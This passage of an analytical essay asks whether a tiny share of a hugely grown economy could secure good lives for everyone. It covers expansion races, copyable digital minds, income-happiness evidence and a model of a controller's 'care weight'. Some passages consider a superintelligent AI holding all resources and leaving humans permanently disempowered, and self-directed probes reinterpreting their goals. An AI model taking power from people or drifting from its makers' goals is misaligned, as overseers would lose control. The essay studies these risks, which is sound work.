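Hanson conceded a good deal ten years later in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008). He still expects life at the front to be as hard as a wild animal's, but he argues that colonists could keep up with the front even if they left a few people behind at each star, and that those few could fill the regions behind it with life. He also argues that conquering a settled star would not be worth the effort. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our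 descendants in a million years, so he offers the wildfire scenario as a baseline rather than a forecast.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

The fullest reply to the wildfire argument is Carl Shulman's, from 2012. He imagined two civilisations that start to expand at the same time, close together in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. If the Locusts were bound to take nearly everything, almost all the resources in reach would go to waste. An even split without waste would be half as good as a universe that belonged to the Eudaimonians alone.

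He answers that the Eudaimonians can behave almost exactly like Locusts until the race is over. They travel at nearly full speed to the most distant galaxies they can reach, and only then start using resources to support good lives. In the meantime, they only have to carry an instruction to do so.

Shulman estimated how much that instruction would slow a colonising probe. The probe already needs an AI to run it, star charts and a library of technology, which might take up many exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of storage. Adding the instruction might increase this by one part in a billion. Storage is also a small part of the mass of a probe that needs engines, shielding and factories, so the probe might travel one part in a trillion slower. Over ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light years behind and arrive less than four days late. Chance factors such as meteorite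 impacts and uneven gaps between stars would affect arrival times far more.

In an infinite universe, even this handicap would eventually let the Locusts get far enough ahead to surround the Eudaimonians and take everything beyond them. But the universe is expanding, and galaxies more than about 15 billion light years away are receding too fast for any probe to reach (Sandberg 2018, *Space races*). As settlers approach that limit, burning resources for extra speed makes less and less sense because fewer places are left to reach, and nobody has a reason to burn the last stars they settle.

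The figure of one part in a trillion is a guess, and the argument works only if it is roughly right. If the true penalty were one part in a million, the Eudaimonians would reach the far edge 10,000 years late. Sandberg cites an estimate that settlers could put a new star system to use in about 40 years, so the Locusts could be well established by then.

Sandberg's own calculations support Shulman on waste. One solar system can supply enough resources to launch probes at 87% of the speed of light. To launch them at the highest speed he considers, a civilisation would need resources from a region about 460 times as wide, which is still tiny compared with the reachable universe. Long direct flights also mean fewer generations of colonists, and so fewer chances for selection to favour the greediest. But all this assumes a civilisation can turn matter into energy with perfect efficiency. He also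 finds that when two groups start together and can see each other's plans, the richer one can beat the other to every target. The Eudaimonians would therefore have to start out as rich as the Locusts, as well as being nearly as fast.

Some readers of Shulman's argument objected that racing for billions of years and then stopping takes great foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. Another objection was that nobody would bother to send happiness across the universe when sending plain replicators would be simpler. He answered that the first launches would require mobilising huge resources, and that a swarm of Locusts is not an exciting cause to rally people around.

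The objection about defence is more troubling, because guarding each star against attackers could use up everything. Shulman thought the enormous distances between stars would protect settlers, and Hanson's point about the resources conquest would take supports him. Sandberg adds that settlers could destroy their own resources before an invader arrived, which would make invasion pointless for anyone who wanted those resources. Shulman conceded that the need for defence might rule out very slow plans, such as waiting trillions of years for a colder universe in which computation takes less energy. Settlers could still use their resources quickly, but Sandberg cites work suggesting that using them too early could reduce their potential value by a factor of 10³⁰.

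The probes' goals might also change along the way. If probes mutated with every generation, as living things do, one that lost the instruction would have a slight advantage. Shulman answers that computers can compare several copies of a file and correct the errors, which makes mutation many orders of magnitude rarer than in biology. This is convincing for accidental storage errors, but less convincing for probes that can think, since they might read the instruction perfectly and decide to reinterpret it. Their makers would have to get the goals right at the start and keep them stable as the probes learn.

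Under the cheap utopia hypothesis, the race could require less sacrifice than the story suggests. The Eudaimonians would have to postpone only their large-scale spending, and the people at home could have good lives throughout. Supplying eight billion people with 10 kilowatts each takes two parts in 10¹³ of the Sun's output, less than the trillionth that Shulman treated as negligible.

### Rivals on the same planet

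Two powers on Earth, by contrast, have no vast distances to protect them and no final galaxy at which their race ends. Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start has four times the production and four times the capacity to make weapons. He expects countries to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another.

It might seem that a country in such a race couldn't afford to give anything away, but a small calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose that two rivals start with equal machine economies, which double every year if they reinvest everything, and that growth is proportional to reinvestment. One rival pays a fixed yearly bill, B, for good lives, and the other pays nothing. If both start with output R0, then after t years their outputs are

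payer: B + (R0 − B) × 2^t

non-payer: R0 × 2^t

If the fixed bill B is 10% of output at the start, the payer ends up 10% smaller than a rival that pays nothing, and the gap never widens further because the bill becomes a trivial share of output as the economy grows. If the economy doubles every year, a 10% gap is a lag of less than two months. If the payments begin when the bill is 1% of output, the lag is about five days. Promising a fixed share of output would be much more expensive. A country that gave away 10% of its output every year would be only a quarter of its rival's size after twenty years.

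The early years are the difficult ones. Giving everyone ten times today's average income would take 10% of output only once the economy is a hundred times its current size, after nearly seven doublings. Rivals who expect the contest to be decided before then have a strong reason to put off paying, and people have to live through those years. A country could start by giving everyone a smaller amount, such as today's average income, which would take 10% of output after little more than three doublings.

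Military spending produces nothing and could take much more of the economy than good lives would. During the Second World War the United States spent around two fifths of its output on the war, and its people still lived fairly well. In the toy case, even a military budget of 99.9% of output would leave enough for good lives. But wartime governments had to look after civilians, because civilians made the weapons and served in the armies. Binder argues that an automated state would need no workers to build its arsenal and fewer and fewer soldiers to use it. He compares it to a petrostate, whose rulers live off oil revenue and can ignore their people. Such a government might spend the last 0.1% on weapons too.

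Forethought suggests that rivals could agree to slow down. Power stations and chip factories are hard to hide, so each side could see whether the other was keeping to a limit and respond if it wasn't. It also proposes an agreement not to seize resources in space for now, since a country that took them could outgrow all the others without fighting. Such an agreement would reduce the maximum size of the economy about a billionfold, but the sufficiency claim would still easily hold, because Earth has enough sunlight for everyone. Binder is more doubtful that limits on automation would last. Every country would have to accept them, but one that refused would be vastly richer within a few years, and he thinks some country would refuse.

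The rivalry might also end because one side won. That would free the resources it had been consuming, but the winner alone would decide how to use them.

### Minds that can be copied

The surplus could also disappear if too many people or digital minds have a claim on it. Human populations grow slowly, and at 1% a year they take 70 years to double. Digital minds could multiply much faster, because an exact copy can be made as soon as there is hardware to run it, and factories can keep making hardware for as long as the minds earn enough to pay for it.

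Suppose a digital worker costs k a year to run and earns a wage of w. While w is higher than k, its owner can profit by running another copy. Each new copy competes with the others, and because land, energy and raw materials are limited, each adds a little less to output than the one before. Wages fall until w equals k, when running another copy is no longer profitable. Thomas Malthus described a similar process in 1798, with human births in place of copies and food in place of hardware. Shulman and Bostrom think that population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime.

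People who need more than k can't live on that wage, and a basic income is the usual proposal for helping them. But if digital minds have an equal claim to it, the income makes copying more attractive, because even a copy that earns nothing brings in another payment. As long as the payment is larger than k, making more copies is profitable, so the population grows until each payment is only just enough to run a digital mind.

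If a fund shared the 80 terawatts equally among eight billion humans, each would get 10 kilowatts. Adding eight billion digital minds would cut each share to 5 kilowatts, which is still plenty. Shulman and Bostrom's illustrative ratio implies that a digital mind needs 44 watts, so each new copy would receive more power than it needs until there were about 1.8 trillion digital minds. Each human would then also get 44 watts, less than half of the roughly 100 watts a person gets from food. Starting from a billion digital minds, reaching that number would take fewer than eleven doublings.

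Paying according to need wouldn't help the humans. Shulman and Bostrom observe that if the fund tried to give everyone an equal benefit, most of the money would go to the minds with the lowest living costs, since the same resources might support a digital mind for a year but a human for only a day. Humans also couldn't count on outvoting the digital minds, who would be the majority in a democracy with one vote per mind and would control both the payments and property law.

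A larger economy would delay the problem, but not for long. Thirty doublings multiply a population by 1.07 billion, enough to cancel a billionfold rise in R. The next table is for a population that starts at eight billion minds and has the Sun's whole output available to it.

| Doublings | Number of minds | Share of the Sun's output at 10 kilowatts each | Share at 44 watts each |
|---|---|---|---|
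| 0 | 8 billion | 2 parts in 10¹³ | 1 part in 10¹⁵ |
| 20 | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 2 parts in 10 million | 1 part in a billion |
| 30 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| 40 | 9 × 10²¹ | 23% | 0.1% |
| 43 | 7 × 10²² | 185% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 24,000% | 104% |

Making minds more than two hundred times cheaper to run allows fewer than eight extra doublings of the population. The population can't grow faster than the hardware and energy that support it for long, but if it merely doubles each time the economy does, N rises in proportion to R and further growth no longer lowers the required share.

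*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people with relevant expertise about digital minds, defined as computer systems with subjective experience. They gave a median probability of 50% that digital minds would exist by 2050, and 65% by 2100. Assuming that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, their median forecast was that digital minds would have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years. The respondents were self-selected, and Caviola and Saad warn that they probably include too many people who think the subject important.

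If the first one had the capacity of a single human, that would mean thirty doublings in five years, or one every two months. The same experts expected the total to match billions of humans within a decade, so they evidently didn't think this pace would continue. Total capacity for welfare also doesn't determine the number of claimants, since one very large mind could have as much capacity as many small ones.

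A few digital minds that kept copying themselves could be enough to use up the surplus, even if most did not. If one mind in a million kept copying itself and its descendants doubled every year, they would outnumber all the others in about twenty years. Perhaps most minds wouldn't want to multiply, since people in rich countries have fewer children than their ancestors did, and designers could create minds with no wish to copy themselves. Error correction could favour restraint, as it does for Shulman's Eudaimonians, but only if every designer chose restraint, and owners who make money from copies would have a reason not to.

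### Limits on reproduction

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a society that wants to keep an equal basic income would have to treat some minds worse than others or limit how fast they multiply. To test whether limits could be fair, they imagine that humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Any welfare system would soon go bankrupt, and societies would surely restrict the machines. If that restriction would be acceptable for humans, a similar one may be acceptable for digital minds who can reproduce that quickly.

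They mention several possible rules. Anyone who wanted to create a mind might first have to post a bond large enough to meet its needs. This would tie the number of minds to the resources set aside for them, but rich owners could create billions while poor ones could create none. A quota of permits would fix the number directly, but somebody would have to decide who got the permits. People who copied themselves might have to share their one vote with the copies. A society could divide the basic income in the same way, so that a thousand copies lived on one payment. This would protect the fund, but each copy would be poor because of someone else's decision.

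All these rules restrict a freedom that many people regard as basic. Shulman and Bostrom note that similar restrictions on humans today would violate reproductive liberty. Reserving the income for humans would avoid limits on copying, but it would deny support to digital minds that may have the same moral status as humans and greater needs. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with past doctrines that people used to justify oppressing other groups, and ask whether it would be much different from racial supremacy. They also discuss the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Under that principle, a limit is easier to defend if it depends on how fast someone can reproduce and applies to humans and digital minds alike.

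A society could also design new minds to approve of the limits and of the humans' privileges. Those minds would not feel oppressed, but Shulman and Bostrom doubt whether consent means much when someone has engineered it in advance. Similarly, many people would object to parents who altered their children's genes to make them support a particular arrangement of property. A further question about what makes a future good is whether humans should keep such privileges at all if other minds could get far more well-being from the same resources.

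Having no limits on creating new minds would also be a moral problem. Shulman and Bostrom expect there to be economic pressure to erase older minds and run newer, more productive ones on the same hardware. This could produce an enormous number of lives that end long before they have to. A bond that paid for each new mind's full lifespan would prevent this, protecting the new minds as well as the basic income.

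The rules would also have to survive competition between countries. Extra digital workers add to output even when their wages barely cover the cost of running them, so a country that restricted copying could fall behind one that didn't. Copies are also easy to hide, unlike power stations, because they can run in a data centre that already exists. Rival countries that wanted to limit their digital populations would therefore need to inspect one another's computers, or at least agree on how many computers each could build.

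## How much a small share is worth to those who receive it

Restrictions on copying would limit the number of claimants, but a society would still have to divide its resources between humans and minds that turn resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency, which Shulman and Bostrom call super-beneficiaries. Digital minds could qualify just because they need few resources to run or can be copied quickly. Their designers could also leave out boredom and tolerance, which weaken most human pleasures, or give them preferences that take no resources to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. A rule that resources should always go where they produce the most well-being would leave humans with none.

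### Three ways to divide the future

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing all resources between humans and super-beneficiaries. Policy A gives everything to humans, policy B gives everything to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives humans 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the rest.

A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, would rate C about 99.99% as good as B. From an ordinary human perspective, they suggest, C may be at least 90% as desirable as A. The first figure follows almost directly from the assumption that super-beneficiaries can keep turning resources into well-being at the same rate. The second is a claim about human preferences, which they justify by arguing that digital minds would make the world many orders of magnitude richer. The moral case for C as a compromise depends heavily on this second figure.

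It can be tested with a little arithmetic. Let x be what each person has, as a multiple of today's average, and let today's average count as zero utility, so that utility measures the gain over the present. If total resources grow by a factor of G and the human population stays the same, A gives each person G and C gives each person G / 10,000. C is then worth this fraction of A:

u(G / 10,000) / u(G)

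If resources grow a millionfold, C gives people 100 times what they have today. Economists often assume that utility is logarithmic, which means that each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of utility. C gives people two tenfold increases and A gives them six, so C adds only a third as much utility as A. However much resources grow, C provides four fewer tenfold increases than A. For that shortfall to be just a tenth of A's total, A would have to provide forty tenfold increases, which means resources would have to grow by a factor of 10⁴⁰.

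The result is very different if utility is u = 1 − 1/x, which rises quickly at first but always stays below 1. A hundred times today's average gives a utility of 0.99, a million times gives 0.999999, and C is about 99% as good as A. The next table adds a curve between the two, u = 1 − 1/√x.

| Growth in total resources | What C gives each person (× today's average) | C as a fraction of A: logarithmic | 1 − 1/√x | 1 − 1/x |
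|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 20% | 69% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 33% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 100,000 | 56% | 99.7% | 99.999% |
| 10¹³ | 10⁹ | 69% | 99.997% | over 99.999% |

Growth by a factor of 10¹³ is roughly what the Sun's whole output would allow at today's energy efficiency. Even the output of ten billion trillion such stars would bring the logarithmic figure only to 89%. The choice of zero point for utility makes little difference. If zero utility were set at a hundredth of today's average instead, reaching 90% would still take growth by a factor of 10³⁸. The "90% or more" figure therefore requires preferences that satiate faster than logarithmic ones.

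It also requires a lot of growth, whichever curve is used. At ten-thousandfold growth, C only gives people what they have now. If the economy stayed on Earth and grew 330-fold, 0.01% would be about $440 a year each, which is extreme poverty. And the table assumes that prices stay the same. In the earlier example, where buyers spend 10% of all output on land, 0.01% of output would rent only a hundredth of the land people need.

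With millionfold growth at constant prices, C gives each person about $1.3 million a year and A gives about $13 billion. For C to be 90% as good, the first $1.3 million has to provide nine tenths of the value of the full $13 billion. A bet is one way to test whether most people's preferences fit this pattern.

Someone with logarithmic preferences would give up a guaranteed $1.3 million a year for a 34% chance of $13 billion a year and a 66% chance of $13,000. Probably few people would accept that bet, and many would refuse it even if the chance of winning were 80%. For them, at least when they imagine such sums, the value of extra money falls faster than logarithmic preferences imply.

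People could have good reason to accept C even if the 90% figure is too high. Policy B leaves humans with nothing, so they would die. In the millionfold case, even someone with logarithmic preferences should choose C over a coin toss between A and B, as long as losing everything is at least as bad as a hundredfold gain is good.

### Why growth weakens the motive to grab

The engineer Eric Drexler (2018) used similar reasoning to argue that the prospect of great abundance could make rivals more willing to share. Suppose two parties each hold half of everything. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of the new total, the other ends up with 70% less than it started with. If the total instead grows a thousandfold and is split the same way, the other party ends up with 200 times what it started with.

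Higher growth also leaves the greedy party with less to gain from a grab, relative to what it can have safely. Under logarithmic utility, an equal split gives it 41% of the gain from taking 90% when growth is 50%, and 92% when growth is thousandfold. If a failed grab left the greedy party where it started, grabbing would be worth the risk only if the chance of success exceeded 41% in the first case and 92% in the second. If failure led to war and left it worse off than that, it would need even better odds.

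Drexler adds that the parties have to expect the expansion. At 3.5% growth a year, a thousandfold increase takes two centuries, so no government has ever had to plan for one. If output doubled every year, the same increase would take ten years.

In a footnote to his later essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler explains why a logarithmic measure of value doesn't capture part of the argument. Someone who receives $100,000 a year might care a great deal about getting $200,000 instead, but would probably care much less whether they got $100 million or $200 million. A logarithm treats the two differences as equal because both are doublings. Likewise, the logarithmic gap between half of everything and 90% of everything stays the same however large the total becomes. Drexler concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the situation from which people view it.

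A curve such as 1 − 1/x would explain the same choice without any change of viewpoint, since the second doubling is worth a thousandth of the first. The two explanations have different implications for what happens afterwards. If the curve flattens, people who receive $100 million will still be fairly indifferent to another $100 million. If the viewpoint matters, they may get used to their fortune and start to want twice as much, which could make a division that everyone accepted in advance harder to maintain.

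Some evidence supports the second possibility. In *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*, Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018) asked millionaires how much more wealth would make them perfectly happy. Among those who thought more money could help, the most common answer was ten times as much. People with $1 million and people with over $10 million gave about the same answers.

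Drexler's argument about risk also works only between parties that can hurt each other. People who can't resist can't make it risky to take their share, so they have to rely on the other party having little use for it.

### How well-being rises with income

Surveys of income and happiness offer a partial check on these curves. *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) analysed over 450,000 responses from Americans in 2008 and 2009. Respondents answered yes-or-no questions about the previous day's feelings, such as enjoyment and worry, and rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. Feelings improved with income only up to about $75,000 a year, but ladder ratings kept rising. People with household incomes above $120,000 placed themselves 0.23 of a step higher than those on $90,000 to $120,000, who placed themselves 0.23 of a step above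 the next lower income group.

Even below the plateau, income had only a small effect on feelings. A roughly fourfold difference in income was associated with a three-point difference in the percentage of people reporting positive feelings, and having a headache was associated with a difference more than four times as large. But poverty made other misfortunes worse. The share of people reporting sadness and worry was 19% without headaches and 38% with them among those with at least $3,000 a month, compared with 38% and 70% among those with less than $1,000.

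Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found that well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income, with no plateau. He used a smartphone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults how they felt at random moments, and collected 1.7 million answers on a continuous scale. The slope was almost identical below and above $80,000. He suggested that yes-or-no questions had hidden the rise at higher incomes, because most people on middling incomes already give the happiest possible answer, so richer people can't score higher.

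Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why their results differed, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They reported in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) that happiness stopped rising with income only among the least happy 15% to 20% of people, at about $100,000. Among the happiest 30%, it rose faster above that income. The researchers suggested that money may not relieve the miseries that remain at high incomes, such as bereavement and depression.

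That compromise may go beyond the evidence. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the $100,000 threshold came from the earlier study and was not estimated. When he estimated the shape of the curve from the data, he found only weak evidence that it flattened at all, and there was little data above $200,000 to test this.

The overall relationship between income and happiness is steady but weak. The correlation between happiness and the logarithm of income was 0.09, and median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Some studies, including analyses of American and German surveys reviewed in *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness*, find no relationship between income and daily happiness.

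These are also comparisons between different people, and happier people may earn more because they are happy. Lotteries avoid this problem by giving out money at random. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw and found that winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players. The difference lasted more than a decade and showed no sign of fading.

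### Beyond the range of the data

Only 1.2% of Killingsworth's original sample had household incomes above $500,000. To study wealthier people, Killingsworth (2024) compared 33,269 people from his own surveys with 49 of the richest Americans and 2,129 millionaires from earlier studies in *Money and Happiness*. The gap in happiness between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people on middle and low incomes. According to Knowledge at Wharton, people on low incomes rated their life satisfaction just above 4 out of 7, while the wealthiest groups were close to 6.

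Among the millionaires themselves, satisfaction varied little with wealth. In the sample of 2,129 that Donnelly and colleagues studied, average satisfaction lay between 5.79 and 5.97 out of 7 in every wealth group, from $1.5 million to over $15 million. Only people with more than $8 million were more satisfied than the least wealthy group, and the difference was small. A second sample of 2,026 gave a similar result, with the difference appearing above $10 million. Satisfaction may level off among the rich, or the wealthy groups may differ from ordinary earners in ways that have little to do with money.

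Taken literally, the straight line in the 2023 paper counts against the 90% figure. A five-point rise for a nearly seventeenfold difference in income works out to about four points for each tenfold increase. In the millionfold case, policy C would then add eight points and A would add 25, so C would provide about a third of A's gain, the same as the logarithmic answer. The line also wouldn't have to flatten soon because of the top of the scale, since someone who started at 65 out of 100 would need more than 300 million times their income to reach 100.

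But the line comes from incomes that differ by a factor of less than a hundred, and nobody has ever had $13 billion a year to spend on personal consumption throughout their life, so extending the line that far is a guess. The surveys also reflect only what money can buy now, which excludes cures that don't exist yet. New medicines could make the next tenfold increase in income worth far more than the last. Many of those gains would reach the holders of a small share too, because a cure or a film costs little to copy once it exists. A larger share would mostly buy more of the things that people can't all use at once, such as land and energy.

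The evidence is strongest for increases from today's world average to about ten times that, and it suggests real but modest gains in everyday happiness. Above that level, the 90% figure depends more on how people respond to imagined choices than on survey measurements.

### Living without work

People who lived on a small share of an advanced economy would probably not have jobs, but the income studies mostly cover people who do. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on several groups who live without ordinary employment or could afford to.

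Losing a job lowers life satisfaction and mental health by more than the lost income can explain, although day-to-day feelings often stay about the same because people have more leisure. In a Danish study of plant closures, workers who lost their jobs had a 79% higher death rate in the first year, and it was still 11% higher after twenty years, despite Denmark's generous welfare state.

Retired people do much better. Over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives, and about 70% of people have little change in well-being when they retire. The main exception is the 20% to 30% who feel they were forced to retire, who fare more like the unemployed. Retirement also seems to speed up cognitive decline.

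When unemployed people reach retirement age, their well-being can rise even if their income and daily routine stay the same. They still have no work, but other people no longer expect them to have a job. In a society where hardly anyone worked, the unhappiness of failing to meet that expectation might largely disappear, though Chan and colleagues expect the old norms to persist for some time, especially if some people lose their jobs long before others.

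Many people want to work anyway. In studies of American and Swedish lottery winners, 85% to 89% kept working, including winners of several million dollars. Jobs provide status, a timetable and a sense of shared purpose as well as money. Other activities can provide some of the non-financial benefits, and older adults seem to benefit from as little as an hour or two of volunteering a week. Chan and colleagues conclude that payments such as a basic income are valuable but far from sufficient.

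That conclusion lowers the value of a cheap utopia but does little to support a larger share. Someone who lacks a purpose on $1.3 million a year will probably not find one by receiving $13 billion. The same may not be true of people's control over their lives. Chan and colleagues report that people who depend financially on a spouse can be content if they chose the arrangement, but are less able to leave an unhappy relationship and are vulnerable if the support ends. In Killingsworth's 2021 data, people's sense of control over their lives statistically accounted for 74% of the link between income and happiness.

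Today, people who have more money usually also have more control. Under policy C, people could have a hundred times today's average income and still depend on minds that held 99.99% of everything, whereas under policy A, humans as a group would depend on nobody else. This difference in control may matter more than any difference in consumption between the two policies, but none of the utility curves include it.

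### Goods that growth can't multiply

Positional goods also limit satiation. However rich a society becomes, only one person can win a race and half the people will have less than the median income. Neighbours who each want to be richer than the other can always use more money.

If happiness depended only on rank, making everyone richer would not make people happier. *Income and Well-Being* (Yu and Chen, 2016) studied 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties and found that higher income relative to others was associated with more positive emotion, but higher absolute income was not. Both were associated with less negative emotion, so making everyone richer might still relieve misery. *Economic development and emotional well-being* followed 33 European countries over time and found that everyday feelings improved as GDP rose, which would be surprising if only rank mattered.

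The value of policy C depends on whom people compare themselves with. Suppose four fifths of well-being follows the curve 1 − 1/x and one fifth depends on a person's resources relative to the average in their comparison group. If humans compare themselves only with other humans, the relative part is the same under A and C, and C is 99% as good as A in the millionfold case. If they compare themselves with whoever holds the other 99.99%, they lose almost all of the relative part, and C is only 74% as good as A.

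People today seem to compare themselves mainly with those around them, so they may not much envy distant digital minds. They would find it harder to ignore human owners who lived in the same cities. *Inequality and Social Rank*, which uses data from 76 countries, finds that a rise in income increases life satisfaction more where incomes are more equal. If that pattern continued, a small share would be worth less in a world where a few people held the rest.

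Most of what makes a life good in material terms doesn't depend on rank. A person who comes last in every contest can still be healthy, well housed and free from pain. Drexler imagined a future that kept today's ranking intact, in which billionaires build starships and the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. The poorest might resent the starships, but they would be far better off than the poor are today.

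Power over others is more troublesome than status. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) lists it with positional goods as something no technology can provide for everyone, because anyone who gains control over others takes it from them. The same is true of military strength. Rivals who fear each other care more about their share of resources than the amount, and thousandfold growth leaves the shares unchanged. Drexler thinks good enough defences could make unequal holdings safe, but he doesn't argue for this in his essay. A controller who enjoys having people at its mercy would also have a reason to withhold even a share it could give away without losing anything material.

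## How much benevolence the argument needs

People will get a small share only if the controller would rather give it than keep it, no matter how much it would be worth to them. The cheaper it becomes to give people good lives, the less the controller has to care about them to be willing to pay for it.

### The threshold

Suppose a single controller holds all resources, which add up to 1, and gives away a share s. It values what it keeps at 1 − s. The gift pays for a fraction s / s0 of the good lives, up to a maximum of 1. Good lives for everyone else are worth ε to the controller. This is its care weight, a fraction of the value it places on having all resources for its own ends. Its utility is then

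U(s) = (1 − s) + ε × min(s / s0, 1)

The controller loses one unit of utility for each unit of resources it gives away. Until everyone has a good life, it also gains ε / s0 units of utility from each unit it gives, and after that it gains nothing. If ε is greater than s0, the controller therefore gives away s0 and then stops. If ε is smaller than s0, it would lose more than it gained from any gift, so it gives nothing.

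Suppose s0 is one in a million. A controller with a care weight of one in 100,000 values good lives for everyone at ten times the resources they require, so it provides them. If its care weight were one in ten million, it would value them at a tenth of those resources and wouldn't provide them. The care weight is also the largest share of its resources the controller would give up for this purpose. Someone on $50,000 a year who cared at the threshold level of one in a million would pay at most five cents a year to give everybody else on Earth a good life.

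If ε is positive and stays fixed, growth eventually pushes s0 below it. With the toy case's costs, s0 falls to one in a million when the economy is ten million times its present size, and to about one in a trillion if the economy uses the Sun's whole output at today's energy efficiency. But a controller with a care weight of one in a million would give nothing until the economy had doubled 23 times. If land kept the required share at 1%, as in the earlier example, the controller would need a care weight ten thousand times as large, and further growth wouldn't help.

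The controller gives everything or nothing here because it values each part of a good life in proportion to its cost. Real benevolence probably values the first dollars more, since they keep people alive. Suppose half of ε is for keeping everyone alive, which takes 1% of the full budget, or about $1,300 per person per year, and the other half is for the rest of a good life. The controller then pays for survival if ε is more than a fiftieth of s0, but pays for the rest only if ε is more than about twice s0. Between those two levels, which differ by a factor of about 100, it keeps everyone alive but poor.

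### Benevolent and indifferent controllers

A fully benevolent controller, with an ε of 1, values good lives for everyone else as much as it values owning everything. It would give up the required share even if that share were large, as in the early years of growth or in a world where land was very expensive. But when s0 is one in a million, it gives no more than a controller with an ε of one in 100,000, partly because the only good it can do in the model is to provide good lives for a fixed number of people. A fully benevolent controller would probably find other good things to do with the rest.

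The hypothesis needs only a slightly benevolent controller. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) argues this for superintelligent AI. People probably wouldn't let an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took almost no resources and carried no risk, and AI systems might care about humans to a similar degree. One reader objected that humans would survive without sharing power only if the AI's benevolence fell within a very narrow range, because an AI that valued humans a little less would let them die out, and one that valued them a little more would share power with them.

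In the threshold model, a small change in ε changes the outcome only when ε is close to s0. A controller with a care weight of 1% could lose 99.9% of its concern for people and still give up a millionth of the economy to support them. The argument is uncomfortable because nobody knows how to measure such small amounts of concern in advance, whether in a person or in an AI.

An indifferent controller has ε = 0, so its utility is 1 − s, which is highest when s is 0, however few resources a good life takes. The controller doesn't want to hurt anyone, but people who own nothing can't survive if it uses all the land and energy for something else.

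### The price of cruelty

A hostile controller has an ε below zero, so it would rather other people did not have good lives. It gives nothing, and it may also be willing to pay to make their lives worse. Let h be the value it places on everyone else's misery, again as a fraction of the value of having everything, and let k be the yearly cost of keeping one person miserable. It will pay if

h > N × k / R

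R is the denominator here too, so growth lowers the share of the economy needed to make everyone miserable as well as the share needed to give everyone a good life. Making people miserable may well cost less, since it doesn't require large homes or good medicine. If k were 1% of c, making everyone miserable would cost one part in 100 million when good lives for everyone cost one part in a million.

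For digital minds, the amounts of resources needed to produce pleasure and pain might be closer. Knutsson (2017) discusses Carl Shulman's 2012 argument that hardware designed to maximize pleasure and hardware designed to maximize pain would be equally energy-efficient. Knutsson replies that nobody has defined units of pleasure and pain that would allow the comparison. He adds that the hardware for pain might be easier to build even if both kinds were equally efficient. Either way, a controller with more energy could produce more of both pleasure and pain.

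The resources a hostile controller needs also depend on the kind of hostility it has. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* (2024) defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, including suffering that the victims supposedly deserve. Spite is a wish to frustrate what others want. A spiteful controller could get much of what it wanted without using any resources, by letting people who want to live die. A sadistic controller has to use resources to keep its victims alive and conscious, so what it can do depends more on growth.

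Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, warn that sadistic or psychopathic people with advanced AI could cause suffering on an enormous scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses "agential" for s-risks (suffering risks) in which powerful beings inflict the suffering on purpose.

This matters even if the controller wishes most people well and hates only a few, which gives it a different care weight for each group. At today's prices, mild kindness and mild hatred both have little effect, because acting on either would cost too much. In an advanced economy, the same controller could easily afford to act on both.

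### What the controller wants for itself

So far the controller has had linear preferences, so the last unit of resources was worth as much to it as the first. More generally, let v(x) be the value it places on keeping a share x of everything, with v(0) = 0 and v(1) = 1. Giving up s0 then costs it v(1) − v(1 − s0). When s0 is small, this is roughly s0 multiplied by v′(1), the slope of the curve at the top, so the controller gives if

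ε > s0 × v′(1)

The threshold stays at s0 with linear preferences, where the slope is 1, and falls below s0 with satiable preferences, where the curve is nearly flat at the top. The next table applies the earlier utility curves to one person who owns an entire economy in which s0 is one in a million. That person has 8 × 10¹⁶ times today's average income. Today's average again counts as zero utility, which hardly affects the slope at the top.

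| Owner's preferences | Value of the last unit, relative to the average unit | Care weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 in a million |
| Logarithmic | 1/39 | 1 in 39 million |
| 1 − 1/√x | 1 in 570 million | 2 in 10¹⁵ |
| 1 − 1/x | 1 in 8 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10²³ |

Logarithmic preferences help surprisingly little. With the steeper curves, almost any concern for others is enough. But the minimum concern required never falls below zero, so an owner with no concern for others has no reason to give, even after getting everything it wants.

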